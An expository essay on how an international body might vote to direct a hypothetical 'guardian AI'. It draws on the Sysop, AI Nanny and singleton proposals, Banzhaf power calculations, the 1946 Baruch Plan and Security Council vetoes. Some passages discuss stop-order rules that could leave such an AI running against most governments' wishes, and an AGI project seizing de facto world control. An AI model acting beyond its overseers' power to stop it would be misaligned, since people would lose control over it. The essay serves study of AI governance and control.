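# Voting rules and veto powers in an international body directing a guardian AI

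## What a guardian AI is and what its governing body would vote on

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) with the power to enforce a short list of prohibitions worldwide and a mandate to do little else. The most obvious prohibition would be on building rival superintelligences, because a second system of the same strength could undo whatever the first one protects. Nobody has built a guardian AI, and no international organisation exists to direct one.

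If governments ever built a guardian AI together, a governing body would have to instruct it. The body's founders would have to settle whose votes count, how many votes pass a proposal, and whether any one member can block what the others want. The evidence on these questions comes from bodies that already vote on dangerous technology or the use of force, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN Security Council, and from proposals that never came into force. How far this evidence applies depends on what a guardian AI would do. The people who first imagined such systems wrote a great deal about the AI but very little about who would vote on its instructions.

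### The Sysop, the AI Nanny and the singleton

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described an early version of a guardian AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. It was a superintelligence that would serve as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system, and he named it "Sysop", short for system operator. People could ask it for anything, including their own upgrade to superintelligence, unless the request broke one of a few rules. It would not kill somebody for you, give you more than your share of the solar system's resources, or upload a person into a computer against that person's will. He called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Most people would hardly notice it. In one of his illustrations, you could do as you liked with the matter you controlled, but if you tried to make it into a laser aimed at someone's house, the operation would fail.

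He argued for a single system because he expected one of two bad outcomes without it. If every new superintelligence founded its own community under its own rules, one of them would eventually be an aggressor and take over everyone who lacked a superintelligence's defences. If defence instead proved stronger than attack, no aggressor could break into a community, but nobody could rescue the victims of one whose rulers created minds in order to torture them. A single system underlying all the communities would prevent both outcomes.

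Nobody votes in Yudkowsky's Sysop scheme. He did not think that even the programmers should decide whether there would be a Sysop, since the answer would follow from the AI's moral starting points and facts that people may not yet know. When a correspondent, Jim Fehlinger, asked whether the Sysop's clients could decide unanimously to leave together and be rid of it, Yudkowsky (2001) replied in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that a Sysop is a superintelligence that has itself concluded that the arrangement serves people best, and that it would abandon the arrangement if it found otherwise. He did not address the unanimous vote. He also distrusted committees, at least as regulators of AI research, because he expected them to enforce whichever guidelines looked most plausible to their members. The same worry applies to a governing body, whose members would probably be diplomats ruling on technical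 questions about a machine they barely understand.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something closer to a guardian with a fixed term. His "AI Nanny" is roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, has access to worldwide surveillance and controls a very large force of robots. It is meant to keep things stable while people work out how to create greater minds safely, and it must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits he picked for convenience. It is strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or quickly raising its own intelligence. Its mandate is broader than a guardian AI's because it must also help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for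 a version that prevents the creation of greater minds forever.

Goertzel conceded that an AI Nanny would "sort of" need a world government. Either one party would install it without permission, or the most powerful governments would cooperate more closely than they do now. He did not explain how the cooperating governments would settle disagreements. The closest thing to a voting rule in his design is the AI's strong inhibition against any action whose result a "strong majority of humans" would oppose if they knew of it in advance. The AI would apply this rule by estimating how people would feel rather than by holding a vote.

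According to the reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe AI Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a benevolent superintelligence directly. Goertzel thinks the Nanny would be much easier because it does not rewrite itself, and he considers keeping goals stable through radical self-modification the hard part. The dispute matters for voting rules because a vote directs a guardian AI only if the system reliably carries out the decision, even when it predicts that the decision is a mistake. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, the choice of voting rule will matter only after most or all of those problems are solved.

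The most general concept is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. The machine might act only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions such as security, which is close to a guardian AI. Bostrom gives only one sentence to who decides, saying that the inhabitants or their elected representatives could set the singleton's goals and actions. An earlier message (Bostrom, 1998) linked the singleton to global efficiency but said that the hypothesis doesn't specify what the efficiency is for.

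Bostrom is more definite about the danger. When a single state governs itself badly, its neighbours may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. None of these correctives works on a bad singleton. A governing body that directed a guardian AI would be in the same position. No rival institution could correct its errors, so any correction would have to come through its own votes.

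### Mandate decisions, authorisations and stop orders

The governing body would hold three kinds of vote. A mandate decision sets what the guardian AI must prevent and by what means. For example, it might require the AI to prevent any training run above a certain size, allow it to disable computers to do so, and forbid it to injure anyone. An authorisation approves one particular action, such as disabling a named data centre this week. A stop order makes the guardian AI halt an action or shut down. Mandate decisions would be rare and general, while authorisations and stop orders could be urgent and would nearly always concern a particular state's territory.

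Every voting body also needs a default rule for what happens when no vote succeeds. For a mandate decision, the natural default is that the old mandate stays in force or, at the founding, that there is no guardian AI yet. For particular actions, the default could be either that the guardian AI waits until the governing body authorises it or that it acts within its mandate until the governing body stops it.

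The default rule changes what a veto does. Suppose a governing body has five members and passes proposals with three votes, and one member, A, has a veto, the power to block a decision that otherwise has enough votes. The guardian AI reports that a laboratory on A's territory is close to completing a rival superintelligence. If the guardian AI has to wait for authorisation and the other four members vote to let it intervene, A's veto stops it from acting and the laboratory keeps running.

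If the guardian AI may instead act until the body orders it to stop, it disables the laboratory without asking. A wants a stop order, but no other member supports one. A's veto doesn't help, because a veto can only block a proposal and A needs one to pass. Next, the guardian AI misreads the evidence and starts dismantling a harmless computing centre that belongs to member B. Four members vote to stop it, but A, which competes with B and does not mind the centre being dismantled, vetoes the stop order, and the dismantling continues. A member with a veto over stop orders could therefore keep the guardian AI running against the wishes of every other government.

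A constitution could therefore allow vetoes over authorisations but not over stop orders. It could also set a low threshold for stopping. If the body has *n* members and a stop order needs *k* votes, the guardian AI continues as long as at least *n* − *k* + 1 members do not vote to stop it. With five members and a threshold of three, it continues if three members withhold their votes. If any one member can stop it, it can continue only while all five acquiesce, which looks as strict as requiring unanimous authorisation.

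Two differences remain between letting the guardian AI act until a vote stops it and making it wait for approval. Absent or undecided members count in favour of the action in the first case and against it in the second. In the first case, the AI also starts before anyone votes. A superintelligence may need only minutes to disable a data centre, and a stop order passed the next morning would not restore it. For irreversible actions, the default rule matters more than the number of votes required.

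In effect, Goertzel's inhibition lets the AI Nanny act by default and sets a very high threshold for stopping it. If "strong majority" means two thirds, the AI Nanny may go ahead with an action that 60% of humanity would oppose.

### Weights, thresholds and chambers

Most of the literature on international organisations distinguishes voting systems by who has votes, whether the votes are equal, what share of them passes a proposal, who holds a veto, and whether separate groups of members must each agree. The law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), add how much authority the voting body has and whether it uses one rule for all its decisions or different rules for different kinds. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and its overview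 is informal, about 20 hours of work by someone who disclaims expertise. A guardian AI's governing body could use different rules for mandate decisions, authorisations and stop orders.

Under weighted voting, members have unequal numbers of votes, which may depend on money, population or bargaining. A qualified majority is any required share above one half, such as two thirds. A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal, and it can be a single member. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the votes to amend its rules, and the United States holds enough to block an amendment alone, giving it an effective veto. At the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, an amendment needs the approval of three fifths of the members, who must together hold four fifths of the voting power. In some bodies, members sit in chambers that must approve a proposal separately.

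Forethought reproduces a count of 266 international organisations from the decades after the Second World War, in which about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security lean towards unanimity, and the strictest rules tend to apply to decisions about money, security and amendments. A guardian AI would fall under security, and most decisions about its mandate would be amendments, so these precedents suggest strict rules.

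Large states usually want more votes than small ones. Barry O'Neill and Bezalel Peleg's *Reconciling power and equality* (2000) gives a reason of principle and a practical reason for this. The reason of principle is that a decision affecting a populous country affects more people. The practical reason is that a powerful state with too few votes may take less part in the organisation or work behind the scenes to undo its decisions. The practical reason would apply fully while states are negotiating the creation of a guardian AI. It would weaken afterwards, since a state cannot easily undo a decision that a superintelligence enforces.

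In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) judge all the major voting systems unsatisfactory. They blame the great powers less than the difficulty of designing a rule that lets a group decide efficiently while protecting each member's legitimate interests. A higher threshold raises what they call decision costs, because more states have to agree before anything happens. It also lowers exploitation costs, the losses that a winning coalition can impose on the members it outvotes, because fewer members can be outvoted. A simple majority is quick but exposes almost half the votes to exploitation, while unanimity protects every member but lets a single state block any decision. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, so that those who care more can have more say. They concede that it may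 be too new and unusual for early adoption.

The right to leave an ordinary international organisation gives states some protection against exploitation by other members. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans ran a regression on organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. They interpret the clauses as insurance that encourages weaker states to join. Leaving a guardian AI's governing body would not protect a state in this way, because the state would lose its vote while the AI continued to enforce its prohibitions on every country. Weak states would therefore probably insist on a higher voting threshold than they accept elsewhere, or on a seat in a chamber of their own.

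### Counting how much a vote is worth

Two measures make the trade-off precise, and both use every possible combination of yes and no votes. Voting power, also called the Banzhaf index after the lawyer John Banzhaf, is how often a member's vote decides the outcome across those combinations. The sociologist James Coleman devised the second measure, power to act, which is the share of combinations in which the proposal passes.

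Suppose a governing body has three members, A with 3 votes, B with 2 and C with 1, and a proposal needs 4 of the 6 votes. The members can vote yes or no in eight combinations. The proposal passes if A and B vote for it (5 votes), if A and C do (4), or if all three do (6). It fails in the other five, including the one where only B and C vote for it (3). The body's power to act is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%.

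A member's voting power is the share of the other members' possible vote combinations in which its own vote decides the result. B and C can vote in four ways between them, and A's vote decides the result in all but the one where both vote no, so A's voting power is 3/4. B's vote decides the result only when A votes yes and C votes no, and C's only when A votes yes and B votes no, so each has a voting power of 1/4, even though B has twice as many votes as C. With half the votes, A can veto any proposal, though no clause gives it that power.

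Raising the threshold gives these results:

| Votes needed | Power to act | Voting power of A (3 votes) | Voting power of B (2 votes) | Voting power of C (1 vote) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 2/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The second column shows the trade-off Posner and Sykes describe, with each extra vote required making a decision rarer. Raising the threshold also reduces the number of members a majority can outvote. It can outvote either B or C at a threshold of 4, only C at 5, and nobody at 6. Yet C is worse off at 5 than at 4, because its single vote can no longer change the outcome. A small member should therefore check whether its vote would still matter before arguing for a higher threshold.

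Both measures treat every combination of votes as equally likely. Real governments vote in blocs and trade favours, so the results reflect only the voting rule, not the politics around it. They are still useful for comparing rules, and for the UN Security Council they show how strongly the vetoes of the five permanent members concentrate voting power.

Combined with a default rule, the same figures show what the guardian AI does. If it waits for authorisation under a threshold of 4, it acts in three of the eight combinations. If it acts until stopped, it carries on in five of the eight when a stop order needs 4 votes, and in seven when it needs 6. Posner and Sykes assume that a failed vote leaves everyone alone, but when the guardian AI acts until stopped, a failed vote leaves it at work, and a higher threshold means more members can object without stopping it. A high threshold on stop orders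 still has an advantage. A coalition that meant to build its own superintelligence would first vote to switch the guardian AI off, and a low threshold would make that easy.

### The first AGI project as a de facto world government

All of this assumes that governments design the governing body. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI, an AI with human-level general abilities, could turn into a world government without anyone founding one.

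Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If it can be solved, a project building AGI has to choose what to align it to. The most obvious choice is to give the project's own board ultimate authority, including over unclear cases and changes to any constitution the AGI follows. The project would then control its current systems and, by default, the later systems they build. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the project may gain such a lead that, unless others check it soon, it could disarm every military and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board would then decide for a while what happens to the world, including whether to hand power back.

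Forethought says that for this to happen, the improvement of AI by AI would have to be fast, go on for a long time, and stay concentrated inside the project with little reliance on outsiders. Nobody knows whether it will be any of these, and Forethought claims only that the evidence does not rule out an extreme case of all three. A private company is the least likely type of project to end up in charge, because its government can watch it and seize control. A project run by one government is harder to check, though other countries might threaten war or withhold essential parts for making chips until they get a copy of the system. A consortium of governments is harder still to check, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer adversaries outside. The note is work in progress on a line of research its author does not plan to pursue, and its recommendations are weakly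 held.

The board's most important power over a guardian AI is its authority to change the constitution. A mandate to prevent a few catastrophes and otherwise leave people alone lasts only as long as the board keeps it. If a simple majority can change the mandate, it can turn the guardian into a ruler. The AI's restraint is only as secure as the least demanding rule for rewriting its instructions. Goertzel's design addresses this problem by giving the AI Nanny a strong inhibition against changing its goals. This protects the mandate from ambitious voters, but it also hinders voters who have found a mistake in it, so he adds a duty for the AI to stay open to the suggestion that it has misread its goals.

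Forethought would instead limit the board's term. It recommends a multilateral project under a coalition of democracies, with weighted votes whose shares stay fixed. The arrangement would be explicitly interim, and the members would have to renegotiate it after some number of years. Forethought argues that people will design a better world government once they have thought longer and have AI to help them. The members would have to vote on a successor, and that vote could fail. The founding agreement would therefore have to specify whether, if the term runs out without a successor, the old board keeps directing the most powerful system in the world or nobody has the authority to direct it.

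## The Baruch Plan of 1946 and its ban on vetoes over atomic weapons

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a leading power placing a guardian AI under international direction. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and to destroy its own bombs once the authority was working. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate who presented the plan, also demanded that no government be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the agreement. The Soviet Union refused, and the plan never came into force.

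### The Atomic Development Authority

In January 1946 the United Nations created a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, led the committee's board of consultants. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the main writer of their Acheson-Lilienthal report, which came out in March.

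Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve roughly the same processes. If each country ran its own plants, inspectors would have to catch small diversions of material at legal plants. The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own or run everything dangerous itself. An enrichment plant in anyone else's hands would then be proof of a violation.

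Baruch kept this design. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and manage every plant that made dangerous amounts of fissile material. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, but governments and their citizens could run research reactors under licence. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. It would also have to lead in atomic research, because otherwise it might not recognise misuse. This monopoly on one dangerous activity, with others left mostly alone, is close to a guardian AI's mandate.

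The Authority would have had no force of its own, however. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how the consultants expected enforcement to work. One of them imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to seize the Authority's plant. He would need about a year to produce a bomb, and during that year the other members would go to war with him and bomb the plant first. The consultants planned no international stockpile of atomic weapons, so the war would be conventional. Lilienthal admitted that the plan was only a warning device but argued that absolute security was unattainable. The consultants did not address who would decide on the war, or by what vote, because they considered this a political matter beyond a technical panel.

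### What Baruch added

Baruch thought a warning device was not enough. He listed five offences, among them possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members could block such a penalty in the Security Council. Baruch told the commission, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

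Baruch wanted to ban the veto because a long debate in the Security Council could use up the time other countries had to respond. A country that seized an atomic plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

A later American memorandum worked out which votes the ban would cover. The Authority would take administrative decisions itself. Lesser breaches would go to the Security Council as procedural matters, on which the Charter gives nobody a veto. Serious breaches would also go to the Council, but the parties to the treaty would have given up their vetoes over them in advance. The Americans argued that this left the Charter's principle of unanimity intact, because states would join freely and would keep the veto on everything else. Mexico proposed an amendment that would also have barred any government from vetoing the Authority's own work, as the commission's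 first report records (United Nations, 1946).

Even without the veto, the Council would still have had to authorise punishment. The sociologist Edward Shils pointed out in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948) that its members could strike deals, and that a violator could flatter or threaten the undecided ones. A more radical idea in the American memorandum was that the treaty might widen the Charter's definition of "armed attack" to include some preparations for atomic war. States could then have responded to those preparations in self-defence without waiting for a vote. This would have changed the default from needing the Council's approval to being free to act, and done more to prevent delay than the ban on vetoes.

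### The dispute in Washington

Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions when they met Baruch's team, apparently because they thought sanctions were politically unworkable at the time. Baruch also consulted the military chiefs. Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, and Carl Spaatz supported them, but Wu finds that none of this advice influenced the decision. President Truman approved both the sanctions and the ban on vetoing them. Nearly two weeks after Baruch's speech, Doyle still advised Acheson, in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* (1946), that it was unwise to raise enforcement before the commission had settled what an authority would do.

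The Baruch Plan's ban on vetoes reversed American policy. In 1945 the United States had insisted on a veto in the Security Council, largely because the administration would not let an international body order American troops into action without its consent. The United States soon returned to that position. In June 1948 the Senate passed the Vandenberg resolution, which favoured removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and the admission of new members, but the committee that reported on it noted that the great powers, including the United States, were still unwilling to give up the veto over the use of force.

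Baruch's reasons for insisting on the veto ban are a matter of conjecture. Wu suggests that he wanted to negotiate the abolition of all weapons and, when Secretary of State James Byrnes refused, tried to make the atomic agreement as strict as he could. Americans also expected any violation to come from the Soviet Union, which was already using its veto often. Shils guesses that Baruch wanted a big Soviet concession to show the Senate, which would have to ratify the treaty, and perhaps wanted to make his own mark on a plan he had largely taken over from others. These explanations all fit a government that expected to help punish violations and never to be punished itself.

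The best argument against the clause came from an ally, the Canadian delegate Andrew McNaughton, who said that military sanctions against a great power would mean absolute war, whether the power resisted by force or by casting a veto. Shils reached the same conclusion. He argued that states threatened by a violator would fight it in self-defence if the veto remained, and in the name of the United Nations if it did not. He considered fighting in the UN's name only a meagre advantage. A UN mandate might have brought hesitant countries into the war or deterred a weaker violator, but the clause would have changed very little against the Soviet Union, the country its drafters had in mind.

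### Gromyko's plan and the Soviet case for the veto

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order of the steps, putting the ban before control. According to a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow (Smith, 1946), he proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had any. The Soviet Union later asked for the bombs to be destroyed within ninety days, with or without a control treaty. In July Gromyko added that each state should punish infringements on its own territory, which would have left a government that secretly built a bomb responsible for enforcing the ban against itself.

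He defended the veto on principle, as part of the unanimity on which the great powers had founded the United Nations. The historian Bechhoefer, whom Wu cites, thinks the Soviet Union took the clause as an attack on the whole postwar settlement. The American delegate John Hancock denied any such intention, according to a press report in the National Library of New Zealand's *Control of Atomic Energy*.

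The Soviet Union also had a practical reason for defending the veto. It was usually in a small minority at the United Nations, and the veto protected it. A New Zealand report on the 1948 General Assembly, also held by the National Library of New Zealand, summarises the Soviet complaint that the Authority would be a trust that the United States dominated through a majority it could always rely on. The votes on the plan itself support this.

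The Soviet Union did not oppose all majority voting. In late 1946 Gromyko agreed that the bodies carrying out control and inspection could decide by majority "in appropriate cases", and in 1947 the Soviet Union offered an amendment to the same effect. It could perhaps accept majority rule in the Authority, but not in the Security Council, where members would vote on using force. Bechhoefer believes that following up the amendment would have moved the argument to the Authority's powers, a much less sensitive subject, and Wu blames Baruch for missing the chance. But Baruch had resigned on 4 January 1947, so his successors were at least as responsible for not following up the formal amendment.

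### The votes of 1946 to 1948

In December 1946 Baruch pressed for a quick report to the Security Council, though several friendly delegations preferred to wait. The Chinese delegate, Quo, said he would vote for Baruch's resolutions but that a unanimous decision might be better. Baruch then offered a compromise. The treaty would list foreseeable violations, which every member would agree on beforehand, and nobody could veto the punishment for these. The usual veto would remain for violations that nobody could define in advance. Gromyko and the French and Canadian delegates were unimpressed.

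The commission adopted the report at the end of the month. Truman, in his letter accepting Baruch's resignation, gave the vote as "ten to nothing, with two states abstaining". The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission.

The second report, in September 1947, went further to meet Soviet objections by limiting the range of aerial surveys and of searches for hidden plants, but the Soviet Union rejected it too. A third report, in May 1948, recorded that the talks had reached a stalemate. In June the United States asked the Security Council to approve the majority's plan, and the Soviet Union vetoed the resolution. In November the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, endorsed the plan by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions, but its endorsement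 was only a recommendation. The commission's talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test.

The United States needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which held a veto, to create a body without vetoes. The plan's voting rule would have bound the Soviet Union only after it ratified the plan. Until then there would be no treaty, which suited the Soviet government because it was secretly building a bomb.

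### Whether the veto clause killed the plan

Some accounts give the veto ban much of the blame for the plan's failure. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the Soviet Union as unwilling to give up its veto when it abstained in December 1946, though its stated objection was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but rejected Baruch's version at once. Shils instead inferred that Moscow had not studied the proposals. Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko attacked the ban on vetoes but said nothing about the rest of the plan, although it closely resembled the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had been public for three months.

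The ban on vetoes does not seem to have been the real obstacle, because the two sides also struggled to agree on other issues, most clearly ownership. In February 1947 the Soviet Union proposed amendments that removed the ban but accepted international management of atomic plants. For about two weeks a deal looked possible. In March, presumably on new instructions, Gromyko called international management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and described it as an attempt by American capitalists to dominate the Soviet economy. At the 1948 General Assembly Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet diplomat, objected that international ownership denied the sovereignty of states and would let the control body paralyse a country's development.

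The two sides were nearly as far apart on inspection. In October 1946 Gromyko said that national control would be enough. A few days later Stalin told an American journalist that strong international control was needed, and in June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed international inspectors who would normally visit only plants that governments had declared. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had already rejected this kind of inspection as insufficient, and Shils doubted that inspectors confined to declared plants would ever have grounds to suspect a hidden one.

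The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for more than two years about the order of disarmament. The Soviet Union demanded that the ban come before the control agreement until the 1948 General Assembly, when it proposed concluding both at the same time. The United States would give up its bombs at the end, after controls were working, but it never said at exactly which stage. Shils considers the Americans' failure to try to design a compressed timetable, in which they would lose their bombs as other countries came under control, a serious omission. He thinks that even a rejected offer would have shown that they had done what they could.

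The Soviet Union had reasons to doubt the American offer. Less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, because "we've got it and they haven't". Bechhoefer argues that by January 1947 the United States had demobilised so many troops that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left America "naked", which may explain why the United States was vague about when it would disarm.

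The Soviet Union was no more sincere. Shils, writing without Soviet sources, believed that Soviet leaders treated the bomb as a minor matter because they did not understand it. Later evidence contradicts him. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, notes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, records that the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government was not interested in the proposals.

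Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. That seems right. Arguments over the veto clause took up the months when goodwill was greatest, and the clause gave the Soviet Union a respectable reason to refuse. But dropping it would almost certainly not have produced a treaty, though this was never tested because the United States never offered to drop it.

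### What carries over to a guardian AI

Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about drawing lessons from one case, and they rely more on how people reasoned than on the outcome. They find that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology frightens people enough, but that support for them is often tenuous and comes from people with quite different motives. In 1946 influential Americans seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, and the leading AI power might do the same.

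The Americans wanted international control of atomic weapons partly because they knew their monopoly would end. But they thought they had time, as estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to get a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. Wu believes this encouraged them to insist on their own terms. The Soviet Union had a bomb about three years after the talks opened. A government or company leading in AI would also base its offer on how long it expected its lead to last. If it overestimated that lead, it could make the same mistake and hold out for a voting rule that its rivals would never accept.

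Much else would differ. Governments controlled atomic technology in the 1940s, while private companies build most of today's AI. People had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and the dangers of AI are harder to picture. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious point beyond which further advances matter little. The Soviet Union could refuse the plan and still catch up. A country that refused to join a guardian AI project might never catch up, which would give it a stronger reason to accept poor terms or to attack the project before it was finished.

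The largest difference from 1946 is that a guardian AI could enforce a decision against a great power without a war, for example by disabling its computers. McNaughton argued that a ban on vetoes mattered little because a great power that lost the vote still had its army. With a guardian AI, the vote would settle the outcome, so a member could use a veto to protect its own laboratory and would lose that protection by giving the veto up. Governments would therefore have more reason to fight over the ban than Baruch and Gromyko did. Baruch's point about speed would also be stronger.

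His last compromise looks more useful here than it did to the delegates who dismissed it. Members could agree unanimously on a short list of prohibited acts and give up their vetoes only over the enforcement of that list. For a guardian AI, this would give every member a veto over the mandate decision but not over authorisations. A state that expected to be in the minority could not stop a particular intervention, but it would know in advance what it could be punished for. It would still have to trust the majority to judge the facts honestly.

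The handover would also need a voting rule. The majority's plan let the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, determine when each stage of the transition was complete and the next could begin. Acheson had written that the United States would decide for itself when to stop making bombs. A country that built a guardian AI and promised to share control of it would face the same choice between deciding for itself and letting an international body decide. If it could veto the decision to hand over control, the other members would have only its promise to rely on, but if a majority could decide without it, the builder might have to hand over control before it believed the safeguards worked.

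## The UN Security Council and its five vetoes

The UN Security Council can lawfully order sanctions or military force against a country that has not agreed to them. No other body has that power worldwide, so the Council is the closest existing equivalent to a governing body for a guardian AI. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each permanent member can block a decision alone, a power that Baruch wanted to suspend for atomic violations.

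### Article 27

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each Council member has one vote, and any nine votes settle a procedural matter, such as whether to put a subject on the agenda. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this requires all five to vote yes. Since its first year, however, the Council has let permanent members abstain without blocking a decision, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore let a resolution through without endorsing it. The United States did so in March 2024, when the Council voted 14 to none to demand a ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan.

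The five permanent members cannot pass a proposal by themselves, because they need four elected members to reach the nine votes required. Seven elected members can also block a proposal by not voting yes, just as a permanent member can with a veto.

Article 27 also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain, but only when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully. A permanent member may therefore vote on sanctions or force against itself. Members have largely stopped observing even this limited duty. On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft that deplored the invasion.

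The distinction between procedural and other matters is a weak point in the rule. In 1945 the great powers declared that if members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, the veto applied to that decision too. A permanent member could therefore use one veto to stop a question from being classed as procedural and a second to defeat it. The same problem would arise in a governing body with vetoes over authorisations but not over stop orders. If the guardian AI were halfway through dismantling a laboratory, members who supported the operation might argue that an order to leave the rest of the building alone was a new authorisation and could be vetoed. The founding agreement would need to define the categories tightly or let somebody without a veto classify the votes.

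### Why the founders wanted a veto

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the veto formula at Yalta in February 1945, before most of the UN's future members had seen it. At the San Francisco conference that spring, the smaller states attacked it, and China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States defended it in a joint statement. They argued that the permanent members would carry the main burden of keeping the peace, so nobody could expect them to act on a decision they had opposed. They also wanted the veto to cover early steps such as investigations, since an investigation might start a chain of events that ended in enforcement. They pointed out that the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had given practically every member of its council a veto, so their rule was less obstructive.

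The Soviet Union wanted the veto to cover even the discussion of a dispute. Stalin dropped this demand in June, after an American envoy went to Moscow. Australia led the campaign to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes, but its amendment lost 20 to 10, with 15 abstentions. During the debate, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft charter to show the small states what would happen if they defeated the veto.

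The small states had to choose between a United Nations with the veto and no United Nations. A government that already had a guardian AI, or was close to building one, would be in Connally's position. It could offer other governments seats in a governing body on its own terms, and they would have to choose between those terms and no seat.

### What five vetoes do to the numbers

If each of the fifteen members votes either yes or no, there are 32,768 possible combinations. A proposal passes if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote yes. The elected members can vote in 1,024 ways, and in 176 of these fewer than four vote yes. That leaves 848 winning combinations, so the Council's power to act, meaning the share of combinations that pass a proposal, is 2.6%. If no member had a veto and any nine votes were enough, 9,949 combinations would win, or 30.4%.

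Most of the fall comes from the earliest vetoes, as the same calculation for different numbers of veto holders makes clear:

| Members with a veto | Combinations that pass | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,949 | 30.4% |
| 1 | 6,476 | 19.8% |
| 2 | 4,096 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 2,510 | 7.7% |
| 4 | 1,486 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 848 | 2.6% |

A permanent member can defeat any proposal that would otherwise pass, so its vote decides the outcome in 848 of the 16,384 ways the other fourteen members can vote. An elected member's vote decides the outcome only when all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members vote yes, which happens in 84 ways. If the voting power of all fifteen members is scaled to add up to 100%, each permanent member has 16.7% and each elected member 1.7%, so the five permanent members together hold about 83%.

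The veto gives its holders less influence than these shares suggest. Without any vetoes, each member's vote would decide the outcome in 3,003 of the 16,384 cases, or 18.3%. With them, a permanent member's vote decides the outcome in only 5.2%, because another member has usually blocked the proposal already. In exchange, the veto protects a permanent member by letting it stop every proposal it dislikes. Without vetoes, switching its vote would stop only about 30% of the proposals that could pass.

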